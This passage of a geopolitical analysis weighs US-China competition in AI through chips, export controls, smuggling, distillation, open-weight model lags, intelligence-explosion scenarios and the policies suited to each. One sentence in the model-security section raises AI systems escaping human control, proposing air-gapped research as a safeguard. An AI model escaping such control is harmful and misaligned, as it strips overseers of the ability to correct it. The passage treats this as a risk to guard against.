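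The other American weakness is dependence on imported components. The United States imports processors from Taiwan and memory from South Korea. American chipmakers also get more than 5% of their equipment and materials from China, which has about 90% of the rare earths that chipmaking needs, according to *New report shows US chip industry's reliance on China* (Ruberry, 2026). Even a small share of imports can matter. For example, the fibre-optic cables that connect AI chips need germanium, and China produces about 79% of the world's supply.

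Using input-output tables, Epoch AI estimated that China is 2.7 times as exposed as the United States to an interruption in chip supplies. One likely reason is that so many Chinese factories put chips into phones, cars and other goods.

### Export controls and their effects

The United States restricts sales to China of advanced AI chips, high-bandwidth memory and the equipment needed to make advanced chips. Since 2020 it has also progressively cut off Chinese AI chip designers from foreign manufacturers such as TSMC. It holds that Huawei's AI chips contain American technology, so it can treat their use in other countries as a breach of its rules.

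The policy was changing again in December 2026. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) describes an American escalation that includes a new interim rule from the Commerce Department. Rhodium Group, in *Recursive Self-Denial*, thinks the US is more likely to take a middle course than to bargain with China over the controls or enforce them strictly. Congress was also considering the MATCH Act, which would press the Netherlands and Japan to stop servicing restricted machines already in Chinese factories. Without servicing, those machines would gradually wear out.

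China's controls cover minerals. China restricted gallium and germanium in 2023, and later dysprosium and terbium, two rare earths used in nearly all high-strength magnets. In October 2025 it announced a much broader rule. Companies anywhere would need a Chinese licence to trade a magnet, or a product containing one, if Chinese dysprosium or terbium made up as little as 0.1% of it. China postponed the rule for a year under a trade truce in November 2025. In August 2026, Goujon and colleagues still regarded it as a threat, though they thought China might be unable to enforce it widely.

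Huawei's chip designs are the clearest evidence that the American controls work. One of its main chips for 2026, the Ascend 950PR, has half the memory bandwidth of its best chip from 2025, probably because Huawei couldn't get enough high-bandwidth memory and built the new chip around a slower type. But Chinese companies had bought more than 10 million stacks of foreign memory before the memory controls began in December 2024, which delayed much of the effect until 2026.

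American AI companies spent five times as much on data centres as Chinese ones in 2022 and 2023, and ten times as much in 2025. This is weaker evidence of the effect of export controls, because American companies also had far more money to spend. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, reportedly told investors in May 2026 that a shortage of compute was the main reason China lagged behind the United States.

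Smuggling has weakened the controls considerably. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China through 2025, about a third of the country's AI compute, with a range from 290,000 to 1.6 million. It made one estimate from reports of chips leaving legitimate supply chains and another from evidence of sales inside China, and the two overlapped substantially. Nanos and colleagues put the total at more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips. At OpenAI's 1.1 kilowatts per H100-equivalent, that would be about 1.4 million H100-equivalents, near the top of Epoch AI's range, though their total may include chips that arrived in 2026.

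Customs records support the idea that many chips pass through third countries. Juniewicz found in *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia* that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. The mismatch is consistent with smuggling but doesn't prove it.

Controls on equipment have had mixed results too. KrASIA reports that China's direct imports of American chipmaking equipment fell by more than 34% in 2025, to about $2 billion, while imports from Singapore rose to $5.7 billion and those from Malaysia more than doubled to $3.4 billion. American companies remain an important source of advanced tools, so China has probably lost less than the fall in direct shipments suggests.

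The controls also give Chinese factories a reason to buy Chinese equipment. In the seven quarters after mid-2024, the five leading foreign toolmakers' sales in China shrank by an average of 3% a year, while those of the top five Chinese toolmakers grew by 36% a year. China was already trying to replace foreign suppliers, so the controls may have caused only part of that growth. Foreign companies still have about three quarters of the Chinese market.

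There is less evidence on China's mineral controls. Goujon and colleagues report that tight germanium supplies have limited production of fibre-optic cable, but they give no figure for lost output. The threat of wider restrictions may matter more, because new rare-earth mines outside China take about eight years to open. Countries that rely on Chinese supplies therefore can't replace most of them before 2030.

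### Does China's industrial strength help it lead in AI?

The optimistic view for China is that AI will depend increasingly on deployment in factories, vehicles and robots, where China is strongest. Chinese companies make up an estimated 63% of the supply chain for humanoid robots. Replacing all the Chinese parts in one version of Tesla's humanoid, Optimus, would raise its cost from $46,000 to $131,000, according to Morgan Stanley. In cities such as Shenzhen, designers can get a new part quickly, test it and change the design, which helped the Chinese company DJI dominate the market for civilian drones. Robots at work would also produce data that developers could use to train better ones.

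State direction of industry has worked in China before. The government reportedly told telecom operators to reserve at least 70% of their equipment purchases for Huawei and ZTE when building 4G networks, and over 90% for 5G. Those protected sales helped the two companies compete abroad, and since 2018 they have made about half of all 5G radio equipment sales outside China and the G7. The government now wants AI in 70% of the economy by 2027 and 90% by 2030, though Goujon and colleagues find these targets vague and hard to measure.

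The pessimistic reading is that China makes more than its people and companies will buy, so it has to sell abroad, often below cost, and depends on other countries keeping their markets open. In Rhodium's "Winning" scenario, trade barriers leave Chinese makers of older chips with idle factories. These chipmakers buy less equipment, so Chinese toolmakers have less money for research. State support keeps some progress going, but not enough to replace the foreign machines that advanced chips require.

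China's AI companies already face weak demand. The six leading ones earn about 10% as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic do together, according to Epoch AI. Many of their models are free to download, which attracts users but brings in little money for the next model. Few of the new humanoid robots work in factories, so they provide little data about factory work.

Rhodium's own projections show consumption growing twice as much in China as in the United States between 2025 and 2035. That would create a larger home market for AI, which counts somewhat against the pessimistic reading. However, the projections come from a general economic model and don't measure demand for AI products.

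The optimistic reading has better support for robots and other devices, where China already has the suppliers and factories, than for large AI models before 2030. More factories and electricity would help China install and run AI chips, but they can't quickly replace the lithography machines and high-bandwidth memory it lacks.

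## How does the answer change who leads in AI?

The United States would probably lead a software-only intelligence explosion, because American companies already own most of the world's AI chips and have the strongest models. If progress depends on new hardware, the United States will keep its lead only while it and its allies add computing capacity fast enough to stay ahead of China. China's factories and power stations would matter most if robots started building more factories and robots.

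| | Software-only explosion | Progress limited by hardware | Automated industrial growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| What decides leadership | Chips already installed, the best algorithms and an early start | Yearly growth in chips, and the money and power to run them | How early robots and factories start to multiply, and how fast |
| How long a lead lasts | Months, but each month is worth more and more progress | Years, until a faster-growing rival catches up | Possibly decades, if growth keeps accelerating and rivals can't copy |
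| Value of chips already held | Very high | High at first, then falling as newer chips outnumber them | Moderate |
| Value of new power plants | Low, because they come too late | High | Very high |
| Value of new factories | Low, for the same reason | High for chips and memory | Very high for almost all goods |
| Who gains influence | A few American companies | The US, Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands | China, the Gulf states and other countries that can build quickly |

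Forethought expects power to be most concentrated in a software-only explosion, where a single company could pull far ahead of the others. An industrial explosion would spread power most widely, because it needs mines, builders and energy producers in many countries. Authoritarian governments might have an advantage in an industrial explosion if they can expand industry with fewer restrictions.

### Why chips matter even if software drives progress

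The chips a company holds at the start of an explosion determine how many AI researchers it can run and how many experiments they can do. Suppose two companies have identical software, but one has a tenth as many chips as the other. If the company with more chips can run the equivalent of 20 million researchers, the other can run the equivalent of 2 million, with a tenth of the compute for experiments.

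In the model from *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, a company with a tenth of a larger company's labour and experiment compute has a tenth of its research effort. The smaller company's progress is then slower by a factor of 10^λ. If λ is 0.6, that factor is about 4, so progress that takes the larger company six months takes the smaller one two years. This holds whether labour and compute are complements or substitutes, because both are smaller by the same factor.

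New factories would come too late to change this, because they take years to build and progress becomes ten times as fast after 17 months in the example from Chan and colleagues. A company could get more chips sooner by renting them from others or serving fewer customers. A company with much better algorithms than its rivals could also afford to pay more than they could for each chip.

### A six-month lead in software

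Suppose two developers have the same number of chips, and one automates its research six months before the other. Both follow the accelerating equation with the values Chan and colleagues use (*r* = 1.39 and a first doubling of 4.5 months). Software quality *t* months after automation is then

A = (1 − t/19)^(−2.56)

relative to its level at automation. The 19 is the month in which the equation reaches infinity, and 2.56 is 1 ÷ 0.39. The last two columns show how large the leader's advantage would be if progress stayed steady or slowed down.

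| Months after the leader automates | Leader's quality | Follower's quality | Ratio, *r* = 1.39 | Ratio, *r* = 1 | Ratio, *r* = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 2.6 | 1.0 | 2.6 | 2.5 | 2.4 |
| 9 | 5.2 | 1.6 | 3.3 | 2.5 | 2.2 |
| 12 | 13 | 2.6 | 4.9 | 2.5 | 2.0 |
| 15 | 54 | 5.2 | 10 | 2.5 | 1.9 |
| 17 | 321 | 9.2 | 35 | 2.5 | 1.8 |

With accelerating progress, the leader's advantage grows from 2.6-fold to 35-fold in eleven months, even though the follower stays exactly six months behind. If software stopped improving after a 300-fold gain, the leader would reach that limit around month 17, and the follower would reach it around month 23, eliminating the leader's advantage.

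A short lead therefore becomes permanent only if the leader uses it to gain a lasting advantage, such as most of the world's chips or a way to stop its rivals. Chan and colleagues warn that a state could turn a modest lead in military research into a decisive one, for example in cyberspace, and that rivals who expect this might threaten or take preemptive action.

### A fivefold lead in compute

When progress depends on hardware, a large lead can disappear in a few years without any copying. Suppose one country has five times the compute of its rival. Its compute doubles every year and the rival's triples. The rival catches up when

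5 × 2^t = 3^t

which gives t = ln 5 ÷ ln 1.5, or about 4.0 years. After four years, the first country has 80 units and the rival has 81.

Better algorithms would delay this. If efficiency grows sixfold a year, a four-month lead in algorithms is worth about 1.8 times as much compute (6^(1/3)). The rival would need another year and a half to make up for that.

Epoch AI's optimistic forecast for Huawei and its forecast for Nvidia both imply that output roughly doubles every year, so China's compute is not growing much faster than that of the United States. The gap would start to close if American spending levelled off. If Chinese compute doubled every year and American compute grew 46% a year, the present sevenfold gap would take about six years to close.

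### How quickly can rivals copy?

Rivals don't have to repeat all of a leader's research. When OpenAI announced its reasoning model o1, it published a graph showing that performance improved with more inference compute. Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) argues that the graph alone made similar systems much easier to build. Employees who leave for a rival also know which ideas worked and which failed. That probably helps domestic rivals more than foreign ones, because people change employers more easily than countries.

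Distillation, or training a model on a stronger model's outputs, lets a developer copy abilities without knowing how the original works. In September 2026, three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies of doing this on an industrial scale, according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* (2026). In Reuters' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (2026), one American official called distillation the main reason Chinese models had narrowed the gap, while two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several.

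Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, give the best public measure of how quickly others catch up. Many of the strongest are Chinese. In May 2026 Epoch AI found that open-weight models had trailed the best closed models by an average of four months since January, compared with three months in its October 2025 estimate. The gap is larger on some tasks. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts it at six to seven months for cybersecurity and about seven months for a test of understanding furniture assembly.

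Public benchmarks may make these models look closer than they are. *How far behind are open models?* finds that the gap is almost twice as large on private benchmarks as on public ones. But the models are good enough for much paid work. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, judge that two Chinese models, GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3, can do many of the coding and agent tasks behind Anthropic's rapid revenue growth.

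A four-month lag matters much more when progress is accelerating. In month 17 of the software example, the leader is 17 times ahead of a rival that copies everything four months late. With a seven-month lag the leader is 47 times ahead, and with a one-month lag about 3 times. To keep up, rivals would have to copy faster and faster.

The leader could also make copying harder by keeping its best models for its own research, which would end distillation, and by not publishing its methods. A commenter on the LessWrong version of *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* argues that leaks and spying happen at human speed, so even a lead of months might be enough. The commenter also expects cyberattacks on the leader to become much harder as its AI improves.

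Theft is the main exception. Someone who steals a model's weights, the numbers that training produces, immediately gets all the progress made up to that day. But the thief still needs chips to keep up. A thief who drew level this way but had only a tenth of the leader's compute would progress at about a quarter of the leader's pace and fall behind again. A short lead is therefore hardest to overcome when the leader is secretive, well protected against theft and far ahead in chips.

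### Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?

Forethought asks whether a country could turn a lead in AI into almost all of the world's economic output without attacking anyone. At present, two countries that grow at the same percentage rate keep the same relative size. If AI and robots make growth accelerate with the size of the economy, the larger one pulls ahead. Forethought illustrates this with the equation

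Y(t) = Y₀ ÷ (1 − kY₀t)

where Y₀ is a country's initial output and k is a constant. Suppose two separate economies start with 60% and 40% of world output. By the time the larger one has grown tenfold, the smaller one has grown only 2.5-fold, and the larger one's share has risen to 86%. When the larger one has grown a hundredfold, its share is 98%.

Trade makes this harder for a single country. The United States produces about a quarter of world output, so the other countries could trade among themselves and outgrow it. To win, a country or trading bloc needs more than half of world output, which the United States and its allies together already have. Britain's share rose eightfold during the Industrial Revolution, and Forethought estimates that a similar rise would take the United States alone to about 70%.

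No country makes everything it needs, so cutting off trade would also be expensive. The United States would have to rediscover much of what ASML knows before it could make more advanced chips. Forethought replies that a country growing extremely fast might accept a temporary loss or separate gradually, and could get better terms of trade by threatening to separate.

Forethought finds copying the most convincing objection. AI could supply abundant expertise, but most of the world's factories and workers are outside the United States. American companies would earn more by selling their AI abroad. If that AI directed workers in German factories, for example, many of the new robots would be in Germany. To prevent this, the US government would have to block profitable sales, which would make Americans poorer in the short run. Forethought tentatively concludes that the leading country could outgrow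 the world only with a large, coordinated effort to stop technology from spreading. It thinks a bloc of the United States and its allies that excluded authoritarian countries would be most likely to try.

Forethought thinks it is plausible, though less likely, that a single company could do this. The company would need a monopoly on the best AI, and would have to build more physical capital than everyone else combined before losing that monopoly. If it began with $1 trillion of robots and factories that doubled every month, it would have $512 trillion after nine months, more than the roughly $400 trillion in the rest of the world. If they doubled every year instead, reaching $400 trillion would take almost nine years, and the rest of the world would be growing too.

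A larger economic model gives similar results. *Decisive Economic Advantage* (Sytsma, 2026), a study for the research organisation RAND, simulates a leader and a follower whose technology, use of AI and hardware affect one another. In about half of 4,000 simulations, the leader's income reached 100 times the follower's within 20 years. In 96% of those cases, a technological lead tended to widen itself, as it would in an intelligence explosion. In most of the others, the leader pulled ahead by reinvesting its income in hardware, so a lasting lead doesn't strictly require an explosion.

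These shares aren't forecasts, because they depend on the ranges Sytsma chose. In more than 60% of the range for the growth of the technology gap, a lead widens itself. The upper end is set by assuming that the leader keeps a quarter of its extra software progress after rivals copy the rest. Nobody has measured that fraction, and if it were zero, the lead would no longer widen itself.

Even in the simulations with an explosion, the income gap took about ten years on average to reach a hundredfold. Turning better software into a dominant economy takes much longer than improving the software, so rivals would have time to respond unless the leader used its advantage to stop them.

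A head start can matter more than size in industrial growth. China manufactures about 1.75 times as much as the United States. If robots doubled industrial capacity every year, the United States could make up that difference by starting about ten months earlier. If doubling took three years, the head start would have to be about two and a half years. There is one reason in Coefficient Giving's growth model why rich countries might start first. In the model, a task is worth automating once a machine can do it more cheaply than a person, which happens sooner where labour is expensive relative to its productivity.

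### Does slower progress favour China?

One view is that China benefits from delay because it needs time to build its own chip industry. The International Center for Law & Economics' *US Export Controls on AI and Semiconductors* argues that export controls are much more useful if transformative AI arrives within two or three years than if it takes a decade. Kyle Chan said in written testimony to a US House committee in April 2026 that the United States would have the decisive advantage "if everything boiled down to compute and the race to AGI". AGI (artificial general intelligence) is AI that matches people at most kinds of thinking. Slower progress would make China's strengths in cheap models, devices and factories matter more.

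Anthropic's *2028* (2026) argues that time could instead widen the American lead. It cites a forecast that Huawei's output will be 4% of Nvidia's in 2026 and 2% in 2027. Anthropic says more compute allows more experiments, which lead to better algorithms, so an advantage in chips compounds. It thinks the United States could secure a lead of 12 to 24 months with tighter controls and less distillation.

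Anthropic competes with Chinese developers and would benefit from the policies it recommends. ChinAI's *Anthropic’s Dogma on US-China AI Competition* accuses the company of unfounded confidence and of ignoring contrary evidence. Anthropic's argument also assumes that algorithms can't replace compute. If that is true, a software-only explosion is much less likely, but a country with more chips can keep its lead for longer.

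Anthropic also accepts that China could make up for weaker models by adopting AI faster across its economy and selling it cheaply abroad. The two views are partly about different periods. Until 2030, China's chip shortage will probably keep it behind in compute even if AI improves slowly. In the 2030s, a slower pace would favour China more, especially if it learned to make advanced chipmaking machines or if robots made industrial capacity the main limit.

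### What this means for policy

Jake Sullivan, a former US national security adviser, and Tal Feldman recommend that governments match policy to the future they expect. Their essay, reprinted by Kritik Bakış as *Geopolitics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, describes eight futures, based on whether AI will reach superintelligence, whether rivals can easily copy it, and whether China is really racing to the frontier.

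**Export controls.** In a software-only explosion, controls on chips help only if they work before it starts, because a rival can still use every chip it already has. Controls on chipmaking equipment take years to reduce the supply of chips, so they are mainly useful if progress is slow. *Chip production policy won't matter as much as you'd think* argues similarly that policies to build chip factories come too late if powerful AI is near, and that if it is far off, using AI well matters more than making the chips. After discussion, its author accepted that export controls would probably matter.

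Brookings' *If superintelligence isn't imminent, the Trump administration may be right to loosen* (2026) argues for selling China more advanced chips, on the grounds that strict controls reduce American companies' sales and encourage China to replace American suppliers. It relied on the claim that AI progress had levelled off, which METR's later finding of faster progress at Anthropic has made outdated. The argument about lost sales would still apply if progress slowed.

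Sytsma simulated a trailing side trying to hold back a leader with five times its income. Restricting the leader's chips, supply chains and construction kept the gap from reaching a hundredfold in 6% of simulations with an explosion and 67% of those without one. China's control of minerals gives it some power to try this against the United States. Acting earlier worked better, which could tempt a country to act before it knows whether an explosion has begun.

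New power plants would do little for a software-only explosion that lasts a year or two. They are essential if hardware limits progress, and matter even more if robots are expanding industry. A government that spends heavily on power is therefore betting that progress will be slower, although homes and factories could use the electricity if AI companies didn't need it.

**Model security.** Protecting model weights and research secrets helps in every case, but it helps most in a software-only explosion, when one theft could transfer years' worth of progress. Chan and colleagues suggest running some automated research on networks with no outside connection, which would also make it harder for AI systems to escape human control. But secrecy can hide dangerous research from the public, so independent inspectors would need access.

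**Allied suppliers.** During a software-only explosion, the leader could manage for some months without new chips from its allies. In the other two cases, it would depend on those allies every year. Goujon and colleagues argue that the United States can match China's scale only by combining its market and production with those of its partners. They report that an export-control order made other countries worry about relying on American AI when it suddenly cut off all users from Anthropic's Fable 5, days after launch. Open-weight models appeal to those countries because nobody can withdraw access to them.

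**International agreements.** Countries would have to agree on limits to a software-only explosion before the explosion started, and inspectors would need to see what research was running inside data centres. If hardware limits progress, governments have more time and can count chips and power connections. With automated industry, more countries would have to agree, because many would own part of it. Chan and colleagues recommend research on verification, sharing reports of incidents, and war games to practise for an explosion. They also want countries to say in advance whether and how they would try to deter a rival from expanding automated research.

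It helps in all three cases to improve model security, report automated research to governments, test verification methods and maintain reliable relations with allies. Building chip factories and restricting chipmaking equipment are mostly bets against an explosion in the next few years. Selling China many more advanced chips is also a bet against one, and is harder to reverse because a government can't take back the chips China already has.
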